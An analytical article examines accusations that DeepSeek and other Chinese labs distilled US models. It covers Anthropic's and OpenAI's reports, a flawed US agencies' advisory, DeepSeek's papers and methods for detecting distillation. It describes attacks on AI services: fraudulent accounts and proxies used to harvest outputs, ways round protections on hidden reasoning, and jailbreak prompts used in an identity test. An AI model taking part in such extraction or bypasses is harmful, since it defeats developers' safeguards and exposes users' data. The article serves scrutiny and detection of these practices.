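According to rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that tighter customer checks and distillation defences make stealing a model's weights relatively more attractive, and that its security measures don't cover the most sophisticated state attackers.

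## Do other companies and the US government support OpenAI's account?

Only OpenAI, and perhaps Microsoft, can confirm what OpenAI found in its account records. Microsoft's researchers reportedly saw suspicious traffic in 2024. Other developers can report whether DeepSeek distilled their models. Anthropic has done so twice, and its second report gives a far larger number for DeepSeek than its first. Three US agencies have also accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models, but some of the dates in their advisory are impossible.

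### Anthropic's first count

Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges in February 2026. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the total, although Anthropic listed it first.

The content of the requests is stronger evidence than their number. Anthropic saw DeepSeek's accounts give Claude grading tasks and ask it for step-by-step reasoning. It also saw them ask for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. An engineer comparing models on a benchmark or looking for help with code would have little reason to make such requests.

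In one of the memo's more cautious claims, OpenAI wrote that it "believe[s]" DeepSeek used routers to access other US labs' models. Anthropic supported this claim eleven days later when it reported, based on its own records, that DeepSeek had accessed Claude through proxy services and fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions but published different kinds of support. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. For DeepSeek, Anthropic relied on request metadata that it said led to specific researchers, but outsiders cannot examine this metadata.

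### Twelve million exchanges in two weeks

Anthropic published its second report on 10 September, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic attributed over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July 2026, about 80 times the total it had attributed to the company in February. DeepSeek was therefore collecting Claude's outputs months after Anthropic had announced stronger defences.

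| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

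The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot are calculated as if both companies were active for the full three months. DeepSeek's two weeks may have been unusually busy, so an annual figure extrapolated from them would be unreliable.

Anthropic's explanation for the DeepSeek traffic was that DeepSeek had secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and served them Claude's answers. The customers were using coding harnesses, programs such as Claude Code or OpenCode that let a model read files and run commands. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's system tagged these users and relayed requests from a selection of them to Opus, one of Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek of getting around the protection on Claude's hidden reasoning to collect it in full.

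A developer could gain a lot from such an arrangement because customers supply real programming problems, which are hard to invent, and a stronger model supplies the solutions. The customers would not have known that an American company was receiving their data. According to Anthropic, the relayed requests exposed live credentials for a Russian government database and work on a case-management system for a Chinese city's police.

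Anthropic classed all 12.1 million exchanges as distillation, but it didn't separate requests that DeepSeek relayed to serve a customer from those that it saved for training. The total is therefore not a count of training examples. Anthropic described the same practice at Moonshot, and said only that the company had saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges.

Outsiders could test the relaying claim, unlike most of the others. DeepSeek's customers may still have the answers they received in July, and DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. Outsiders could run the same prompts through the published model and check whether the July answers resemble its output or Claude's more closely. The test would be imperfect, because a model trained on Claude's outputs may resemble Claude, and DeepSeek might have been serving a version it had not released. But a clear mismatch between the July answers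 and the published model's would be good evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's records.

Anthropic also described a tagging step that would have run on DeepSeek's own computers, but didn't explain how it knew. Another case in the same report suggests one possibility: SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, exposed the code for its distillation pipeline to Anthropic by using Claude to write it. OpenAI could have learned about DeepSeek's code in the same way.

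Anthropic found that SenseTime's pipeline also included transcripts bought from data vendors, who got them from people using Claude through intermediaries. Qian had found many claims that resellers sold their customers' logs but could not verify that they did so systematically. Anthropic's finding is a specific example, but a single buyer doesn't show how common the trade is. Anthropic also said that MiniMax had set up its own reseller through a shell company, offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

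### Alibaba, Moonshot and an unnamed attacker

The 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June overlap in time with the 151 million in the September report, so the two figures shouldn't be added. In September, Anthropic said that the traffic had peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day and that Alibaba had used the outputs to train three versions of its Qwen models.

When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba shifted its traffic to a second group, and some of the accounts were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the three competitors were apparently using the same proxy services. A provider that attributed every request from such an account to one company would blame that company for the others' activity. Anthropic evidently tried to separate the companies' requests, but it didn't publish its method, which makes the per-company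 totals harder to judge.

OpenAI made a second accusation on 30 September, against Moonshot. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI reported a coordinated campaign against its reasoning models and linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this link, which was also true of its quoted claims about DeepSeek. According to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, the alleged aim was to improve Moonshot's own models.

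The accusation is more believable because Anthropic had described something similar less than three weeks before. Both companies, which run separate services, reported that Moonshot had found a way past the protection on hidden reasoning. This supports OpenAI's account of DeepSeek only indirectly, by making its general description of Chinese developers more plausible. It adds no evidence about DeepSeek's employees.

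Google's evidence is weaker still. On the day of the memo, Google reported a campaign involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare, but did not name a company. The report is fair evidence that someone was trying to distil Gemini, but it does not show who. Mahmood cited it alongside Anthropic's report in his testimony to the Select Committee.

### The September advisory

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, in the joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

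They wrote that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to produce synthetic training data for models including R1. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of acquiring that data. These accusations go well beyond the quoted parts of the memo, in which OpenAI didn't tie the collected outputs to any particular DeepSeek model.

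The agencies then listed twelve US models that DeepSeek had allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, so readers can check the list against the US models' release dates.

| US model in the advisory | Release | Available before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
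| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Unclear |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano | Probably not |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

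At least eight of the twelve models came out too late to have contributed to the original R1 or V3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also falls outside the agencies' period, because it came out in September 2025, which would not normally be called mid-2025.

The agencies may have used "R1" and "V3" to mean families of models. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released new versions of V3 in March, August and December of that year. If the agencies meant to include these versions, most of the list becomes possible, and only the end date is wrong. DeepSeek could have trained the December version, V3.2, on outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example. But the advisory would then support a claim about DeepSeek's later models and contain much less about the original R1 and V3, which made the company famous.

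The list also lacks o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 most resembled and that prompted much of the original suspicion. Of the models the agencies named, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly a "mini" were available in time for the original R1, and none is a reasoning model like o1. The list may be incomplete, since a model that DeepSeek reached through a router could easily be missing. But as it stands, it does little to support the theory that R1 learned to reason from o1.

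The skills that DeepSeek allegedly copied are also an odd match for R1. R1 was known for mathematics and logic, but the agencies' list for DeepSeek includes legal work, creative writing, "Coach/assistant capabilities" and "API rule-driven tasks". It doesn't include mathematics, which the agencies mentioned in connection with Moonshot. Some of the entries read like labels translated from an internal list of datasets. This is a guess, but the agencies may have had a source inside or close to DeepSeek, which would make the advisory more valuable than its mistakes suggest.

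The drafting seems careless elsewhere. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI released it as an open-weight model in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use it, so Moonshot would not have needed a fake account or a transfer station to access it.

The errors are in the most specific part of the accusation, where readers would expect the agencies to have been most careful, which is a good reason not to treat the advisory as an audited record. They don't show that DeepSeek is innocent, because the agencies could still be right that a campaign took place even if they misidentified the model it was used to train.

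Some news coverage added errors. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* changed V3 to "R3". SecureWorld praised the detail and repeated that the campaign had contributed to R1 and V3, without mentioning that most of the models it listed did not yet exist at the time.

### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The agencies wrote that the six companies had "likely" acted "with Chinese government awareness", but did not allege that officials had ordered or organised anything. CyberScoop went further, describing the practice as tacitly encouraged by leaders in Beijing. SecureWorld pointed out that the agencies presented awareness as an inference and gave no direct evidence of state direction.

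US intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55% to 80%. If the agencies followed that convention, they left considerable room for doubt. Officials also didn't need inside knowledge to be aware, since newspapers around the world had reported the accusation against DeepSeek since January 2025, and China's Ministry of State Security publicly warned about relay services in June 2026. Officials who knew about the trade in general may still have known nothing about a specific campaign by DeepSeek.

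### What Chinese documents show

Reuters provides evidence from outside American companies and agencies. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and reported in November 2026 that distillation from US models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

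In one of its examples, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese for the company's smaller Qwen models. A third example, a February 2026 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan, describes using GPT-4o's plans to help train a smaller model to organise the work of several AI agents.

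All three examples concern other organisations, so the review is little direct evidence about DeepSeek. But the Shanghai paper shows that a Chinese team was training on o1's answers within about two months of the model's preview, so DeepSeek could in principle have done the same before it released R1. And if 5,000 selected answers were enough for a research project, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February were enough for a useful dataset, even though they were only 1% of the total.

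The researchers published these methods under their own names, which doesn't fit well with a covert national campaign. But a university has less reason to hide its methods than a company evading a ban, and Alibaba could publish one project while concealing another. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but don't instruct companies to distil American models.

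### Replies from DeepSeek and Beijing

DeepSeek has said very little about the 2026 accusations. When TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's February report. None of the six companies in the September advisory answered The Next Web's requests for comment. DeepSeek's denial in its R1 paper was about the training of an earlier model, so it doesn't address a claim about what its systems did in July 2026.

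The Chinese government has replied on the companies' behalf, in general terms. Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, The Next Web reported, citing Bloomberg. His complaint is about America's motives, and he could be right about them even if every account in the advisory was real.

Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. By that account, they neither admitted nor denied that particular companies had used fraudulent accounts.

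The companies' silence is weak evidence for the claim that they secretly sent customers' data to a competitor. A company that could rebut such a claim would normally want to do so to reassure its customers, but lawyers often advise silence, and denying one detail can invite questions about the rest.

### How independent are these accounts?

Anthropic's two reports are the best support for the memo because Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate account records. How much the reports add depends on whether the companies identified DeepSeek independently. Suppose each company had a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that both were wrong would be only 1% if they worked independently, but close to 10% if they relied on the same list of suspicious internet addresses, because an error in the list would affect both.

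Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs, which is sensible for catching distillers but probably makes the resulting reports less independent than they look. Unnamed industry partners also corroborated some of Anthropic's February attributions, though Anthropic didn't specify whether DeepSeek was one of the cases.

Some of the advisory's evidence probably came from the AI labs. Several details in press summaries of the advisory closely match Anthropic's February post. SecureWorld mentioned MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and The Next Web described prompts that asked a model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer. The agencies also cited industry disclosures for the networks of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. The advisory and Anthropic's post are therefore probably not independent evidence on these points.

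Other parts must have come from somewhere else. The NSA, CISA and FBI named StepFun, which is not among the seven companies in Anthropic's September report, and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are. They listed Gemini and Grok models, whose traffic Anthropic can't see. Their section on DeepSeek covers 2024 and 2025 but not the July 2026 campaign that Anthropic described two days later. Other US labs may have supplied this material privately. The NSA also intercepts foreign communications, so some of it could be the government's own intelligence, which would be valuable independent evidence. Readers can't tell, because the DeepSeek section cites only DeepSeek's technical report, for the training cost.

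In April, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said the administration would also share intelligence about these campaigns with US AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A company could therefore use a government tip to identify a distiller and publish the finding, which the government could later cite. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that soon after the White House's accusation, the State Department sent a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February, so the cable may not have added any evidence.

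OpenAI and Anthropic also share an interest in accusing DeepSeek, because both compete with it. Anthropic used its February post to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. It's very unlikely that either company invented millions of exchanges. Self-interest is more likely to have affected choices that outsiders can't see, such as how to count an ambiguous request or how much proof to require before naming a competitor.

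An outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement could check some of those choices by examining the metadata behind a sample of the DeepSeek accounts, without publishing the detection methods. This would considerably help establish who used the accounts, but not which outputs entered DeepSeek's training data, because only DeepSeek has those records.

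## Can distillation be proved from DeepSeek's models and papers?

DeepSeek has published R1's weights and a long description of how it built the model, so outsiders can examine both without a US lab's account records. So far this evidence doesn't prove deliberate distillation, mainly because the web contains a lot of ChatGPT's text, and a model trained on it can pick up the same habits by accident. The most promising tests need OpenAI's reasoning traces, which OpenAI doesn't publish.

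### What DeepSeek denies

DeepSeek first described R1 in a January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which it revised a year later. In September 2025 Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025). The denial appears in the same words in the Nature paper's supplementary information and the revised preprint.

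DeepSeek built both V3 and R1 from V3-Base, the model that came out of pre-training. For V3-Base's training data, DeepSeek wrote, "we exclusively use plain web pages and e-books, without incorporating any synthetic data". It conceded that "some web pages contain a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and that V3-Base may have learned from other models indirectly. It added that it "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" in the cooldown, the last phase of pre-training, when developers often use their best data.

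The opening claim covers every lab's outputs, except those already on the web. The cooldown claim is narrower, since it names only OpenAI and includes the word "intentionally". DeepSeek had evidently noticed the AI-written answers, but this passage doesn't show whether it tried to remove them. The passage also doesn't cover post-training, where the reasoning outputs and grades that OpenAI described to the Select Committee in 2025 would be most useful.

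DeepSeek went further in its exchanges with Nature's referees, telling them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples that OpenAI's models generated, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. This denial covers post-training, but only for reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It wouldn't rule out using ChatGPT to grade answers or using Claude in any way.

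Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples, but that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested its method probably worked well enough without them. This evidence that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's outputs makes its denial more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

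### Gaps in the account of R1's data

The January 2025 version of the R1 paper was vague about where R1's first reasoning examples came from. It listed approaches DeepSeek had explored, including "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers with reflection and verification", but didn't name the models. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the passage.

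The later versions are much more specific. DeepSeek wrote that it started from the outputs of R1-Zero, a model it had trained from V3-Base with reinforcement learning alone. The table lists the sources DeepSeek gave for the other post-training data.

| Data | Amount | Stated source | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| First readable reasoning examples | Thousands | R1-Zero's outputs, which human annotators and V3 rewrote | One step used "an LLM" that DeepSeek didn't name, though it was probably V3 |
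| Later reasoning examples | About 600,000 | An intermediate version of R1 | Little, if the account is accurate |
| Other examples, such as writing and translation | About 200,000 | Partly V3's own fine-tuning data | Who or what wrote V3's data |
| Answers for training a safety grader | 106,000 prompts | "Model-generated responses" | Which model generated them |

The biggest gap is V3's fine-tuning data. If it contained ChatGPT's answers, R1 would have inherited some of them even if every other row is accurate. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek credit for describing its synthetic data but not for disclosing how it acquired its data, because DeepSeek hadn't fully explained what it used to get from V3 to R1. Another critic complained in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that the main text of the Nature paper covers the training data in one sentence.

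Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the paper, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" and that others could now verify and improve its algorithms. That is fair for the algorithms, but DeepSeek didn't publish the training data, so outsiders can't search it for OpenAI's text.

DeepSeek offered one experiment in its own defence. It started with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model, because that model was released in August 2024, a month before o1's preview, and so couldn't have been trained on o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o.

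This is decent evidence that a model can learn to reason better without o1's outputs. It's much weaker evidence about R1, which solved 79.8% of the same problems and started from a different model. The starting model also matters a great deal. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning failed to improve two other small models on this contest, and said V3-Base could produce plausible solutions because it had been exposed to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data." Some of that data may have been ChatGPT output that DeepSeek collected from the web.

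### Models that answer "ChatGPT"

The first sign outsiders noticed was that V3 tended to call itself ChatGPT. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) includes an example from a copy of V3 hosted by Hugging Face, so a special instruction on DeepSeek's own website can't have been the cause. But one example doesn't establish how often this happens.

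*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the tendency systematically. The test began with 50 questions in several languages, such as which company had developed the model. A program wrapped the questions in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's training, and kept refining the ones that worked. GPT-4o mini then judged whether each answer contradicted the facts about the model. The strict score is the share of attempts in which the model claimed to be another known system, whether ChatGPT or a competitor such as Claude.

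| Model | Strict score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, before fine-tuning | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after fine-tuning | 8.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, before fine-tuning | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, after fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3, after fine-tuning | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1, after fine-tuning | 29% |

V3 and R1 scored about as high as the other developers' models did before fine-tuning. DeepSeek's fine-tuning data included examples about the model's own identity, but these evidently didn't fix the confusion. DeepSeek may have made less effort than Meta and Alibaba to correct it, or its fine-tuning data may have contained other models' answers. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

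The jailbreaks also inflate the scores, because some encourage role-play. A stricter measure counts only cases where the prompt contained no identity-related keywords but the answer did. On that measure, V3 scored 7% and R1 5%.

Lee and colleagues checked the automatic judge by hand, using random samples of 100 cases. For V3's strict score, the judge was right in 96% of the cases it had flagged and 96% of those it hadn't. These figures measure how well the judge recognised a false identity, not how often the test is wrong about distillation. Measuring that error rate would require models whose training history is known.

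Microsoft's Phi-4 is one such case. Lee and colleagues describe it as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, but it didn't get the highest score, and most of its answers named Microsoft or a collaboration between Microsoft and OpenAI. A developer that cleans its identity data can therefore distil heavily and show little sign of it in this test.

### Web pages full of ChatGPT text

The test can also give false alarms, because models learn from ChatGPT conversations that people post on the web. The chatbot named itself or OpenAI in many of these conversations, so by 2024 "ChatGPT" was probably the most common answer online when someone asked a chatbot which AI it was.

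Llama's results fit this explanation, since its score was highest before fine-tuning, when it had learned mostly from general text. Lee and colleagues also cite web data as a likely reason a small Qwen model often identified itself as GPT.

A simple calculation shows how little the habit proves. Suppose 90% of models trained on deliberately collected ChatGPT answers would sometimes claim to be ChatGPT, and so would 75% of models trained only on recent web pages. Someone who starts at even odds and then sees the habit should put the probability of deliberate collection at

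$$\frac{0.90}{0.90+0.75}\approx 55\%$$

These rates are invented, but any two similar rates would give a similar result. A sign that is common after deliberate collection and very rare otherwise would be much better evidence. If 60% of deliberately distilled models showed it and 2% of other models did, the same calculation would give 97%.

Reproducing text that was never on the web, such as o1's hidden reasoning, could be a sign that a DeepSeek model was distilled. So could reproducing answers that OpenAI sent only to the suspected accounts, particularly if they contained an odd mistake or a watermark.

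Outsiders could also test when DeepSeek's models began claiming to be ChatGPT. V3-Base had only pre-training, so if it makes the claim as often as V3 does, text from the web is the simplest explanation. If V3 makes it much more often, the fine-tuning data is the likelier source. Lee and colleagues made this comparison for Llama and Qwen, but their DeepSeek results cover only V3 and R1. Even a much higher rate in V3 could have an innocent explanation, because DeepSeek could have fine-tuned it on large collections of ChatGPT conversations that other people had published.

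### How similar are the answers?

Lee and colleagues also measured how closely one model's answers resemble another's. A language model compared pairs of answers to the same prompt for style, logic and detail, and scored their similarity from 1 to 5. The prompts came from three sets, two of which had 1,000 prompts each. V3's answers averaged 4.10 for similarity to GPT-4o's, compared with 4.05 for Phi-4's and 3.63 for Llama's.

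Among reasoning models, R1's answers to mathematics problems were as close to o1-preview's as those of OpenAI's own o1-mini. At first this looks worse for DeepSeek, but the same researchers also tested models that DeepSeek had openly distilled from R1, which is a useful check on the method.

| Model tested | Compared with | Score out of 5 | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | o1-preview | 4.68 | Disputed |
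| o1-mini | o1-preview | 4.68 | Same developer |
| o1 | o1-preview | 4.50 | Same developer |
| Gemini 2.0 thinking model | o1-preview | 4.43 | Different developers |
| Llama 70B distilled from R1 | R1 | 3.78 | Student and teacher |
| Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | R1 | 3.77 | Student and teacher |

The known students resembled their teacher less than a Google model resembled o1-preview, so the score can't be measuring distillation alone. Two strong models that solve a problem correctly and set out the solution neatly will get a high score whoever trained them. Lee and colleagues showed that a small Qwen model's score rose as they trained it on the reference answers, but they trained and tested it on the same datasets. They also checked some examples by hand and found that the scores matched human intuition about similarity, but this doesn't show how often the method would wrongly classify an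 independently developed model as distilled.

Other measures give different results about which model DeepSeek resembles. When Lee and colleagues counted shared pairs of words, V3 was further from GPT-4o than Phi-4 and Mistral's model were, and only slightly closer than Llama. *A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that, of four competitors, Gemini and Claude had the output most similar to DeepSeek's. The models were doing classification tasks, such as judging whether a person or an AI had written a short text, so the result mostly reflects whether they gave the same answers and tells us little about DeepSeek's writing.

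*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets* offers some support for a link with OpenAI. Its classifier for identifying which model wrote a response was less accurate on V3 and GPT-4o than on other models. But a shared style doesn't prove distillation, because datasets can have recognizable patterns too. A classifier in the same paper could tell which of five web-scraped datasets a text came from 61% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. If a model learns such patterns from its data, two developers who filter the web in similar ways could produce similar models without either copying the other.

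### Naming the teacher

More recent methods are designed to identify which model taught a given student. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues trained classifiers to choose from a fixed list of possible teachers. Shared words and phrases were unreliable evidence of the teacher, but students copied their teachers' grammatical patterns, such as often putting two adjectives before a noun. The students were small models trained for tasks such as summarising. A fixed list is also risky in a real dispute, because the classifier has to pick a candidate even if the true teacher is missing or there was no teacher.

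*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces individual sentences instead. For each sentence $s$ that a distilled model writes in a context $c$, the method compares how likely the teacher and the original student would each have been to write it:

$$d(s)=\log p_{\text{teacher}}(s\mid c)-\log p_{\text{student}}(s\mid c)$$

A large positive $d$ suggests that the sentence came from the teacher. Applying this to the dispute would mean testing sentences from R1, with V3-Base as the original student and o1 as the suspected teacher. Anyone can calculate V3-Base's probabilities, but only OpenAI can calculate o1's.

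The result could still mislead, because reinforcement learning also taught DeepSeek's models to stop and recheck their work, and o1 may use similar sentences for the same reason. R1-Zero would be a good control, since DeepSeek says it trained that model without fine-tuning examples. If R1's reasoning matched o1's much more closely than R1-Zero's did, the fine-tuning examples would be the first thing to examine. Even then, some of the match might be superficial, because DeepSeek says it gave R1 a conversational style and had it reason in the first person.

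The most relevant result comes from *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (July 2026), which tested seven models that their developers had distilled from R1. For all seven, R1 was the best match among the candidate teachers significantly more often than chance. But when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, their accuracy in identifying the teacher fell to zero.

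R1 was the teacher in those seven cases, so they provide no evidence about which model taught R1. The test's failure with hidden traces matters more here, because o1's traces are hidden. Outsiders who ran the test on R1 and found no match with o1 would have learned almost nothing.

OpenAI could run this comparison properly, since it has access to o1's traces. It would need versions of its models from before R1's release, since later ones might have learned from R1's published reasoning. It could then give the comparison to an outside auditor, along with the results for R1-Zero and for reasoning models from developers it doesn't suspect. This wouldn't require any customer's records or reveal how OpenAI detects suspicious accounts.

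## How much of DeepSeek's low-cost performance can distillation explain?

Even if DeepSeek did train on the outputs of US models, they could explain very little of its success or most of it. Distillation probably did little to lower the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3, because about 96% of that sum was for pre-training, and a teacher model's outputs mostly help after that stage. In post-training, though, they can noticeably improve a model for very little money.

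### What the $5.6 million covers

The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies the hours DeepSeek's chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
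| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, so the V3 figure is what the same hours would have cost at the assumed rental price. DeepSeek later put the additional cost of training R1 at $294,000, according to Scientific American. Together, the two come to about $5.9 million.

Outsiders have checked whether V3's figure is plausible. The research group Epoch AI, in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, used the common rule that training takes about six operations for each token and each parameter in use:

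$$6 \times 37\ \text{billion} \times 14.8\ \text{trillion} \approx 3.3\times10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

At full speed, DeepSeek's cluster could have finished the training run in about two weeks, but it took almost eight. Epoch AI therefore thought the run was surprisingly expensive, if anything, and found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated its cost. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas and reached a similar result of 2.5 million chip hours. It estimated the cost at only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumed a lower price for computing.

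These checks support the cost of one successful training run. DeepSeek wrote in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, which change one part of a model to see what difference it makes. The calculation also leaves out failed attempts, salaries, data and buying the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would have cost $61 million, though DeepSeek could also use them for other models.

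Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax and Zhipu spent much more on computing for experiments than for final training. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI had to assume how efficiently the chips ran. If DeepSeek split its spending similarly, the computing behind V3 cost more than twice the headline figure.

The cost of data is especially easy to miss. During V3's post-training, DeepSeek used examples from an early model in its own R1 series to teach V3 to reason. The table lists only $10,000 for all of post-training and does not list the cost of training the R1-series model.

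The September advisory, as quoted by SecureWorld, makes a similar point about data from other companies' models when it calls the $5.6 million figure "misleading". The figure does mislead anyone who takes it as the full cost of creating V3, though DeepSeek had stated some of the exclusions itself.

But buying a teacher's outputs might have added little to DeepSeek's costs. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1. At that price, 4.3 billion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, would have cost about $258,000. The same amount of usable text would have cost more, because OpenAI also charged for o1's hidden reasoning, but resellers offered large discounts. The larger expense was the research behind o1, which OpenAI paid for. No developer counts a competitor's research in its own training costs, so if this is what the agencies meant, their complaint is about fairness.

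DeepSeek's reputation for low cost also came from its prices. It charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1. Epoch AI thought most of the gap probably came from OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's very small one. Distillation could explain the difference in margins only indirectly, if DeepSeek could afford a small margin because distillation had saved it money on research.

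### Savings that need no teacher

DeepSeek published several techniques that reduced the computing it needed. An architecture called mixture of experts probably lowered V3's training cost the most. An ordinary, "dense" model uses all its parameters to process each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and one shared expert that processes every token. For each token, the layer works as follows:

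1. It gives every expert a score $s_i$ for how well it suits the token.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It adds their outputs, weighted by score, to the output of the shared expert.

If $u$ is the layer's internal representation of the token and $E_i$ is an expert, the result is

$$h = u + E_{\text{shared}}(u) + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top 8}} \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top 8}} s_j}\,E_i(u)$$

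Most tokens could end up going to a few experts, leaving the others largely unused. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score when selecting the eight. After every training step, it lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

*How DeepSeek Did It* gives the computing that three models needed for each token of training:

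| Model | Billions of operations per token |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 394 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,448 |

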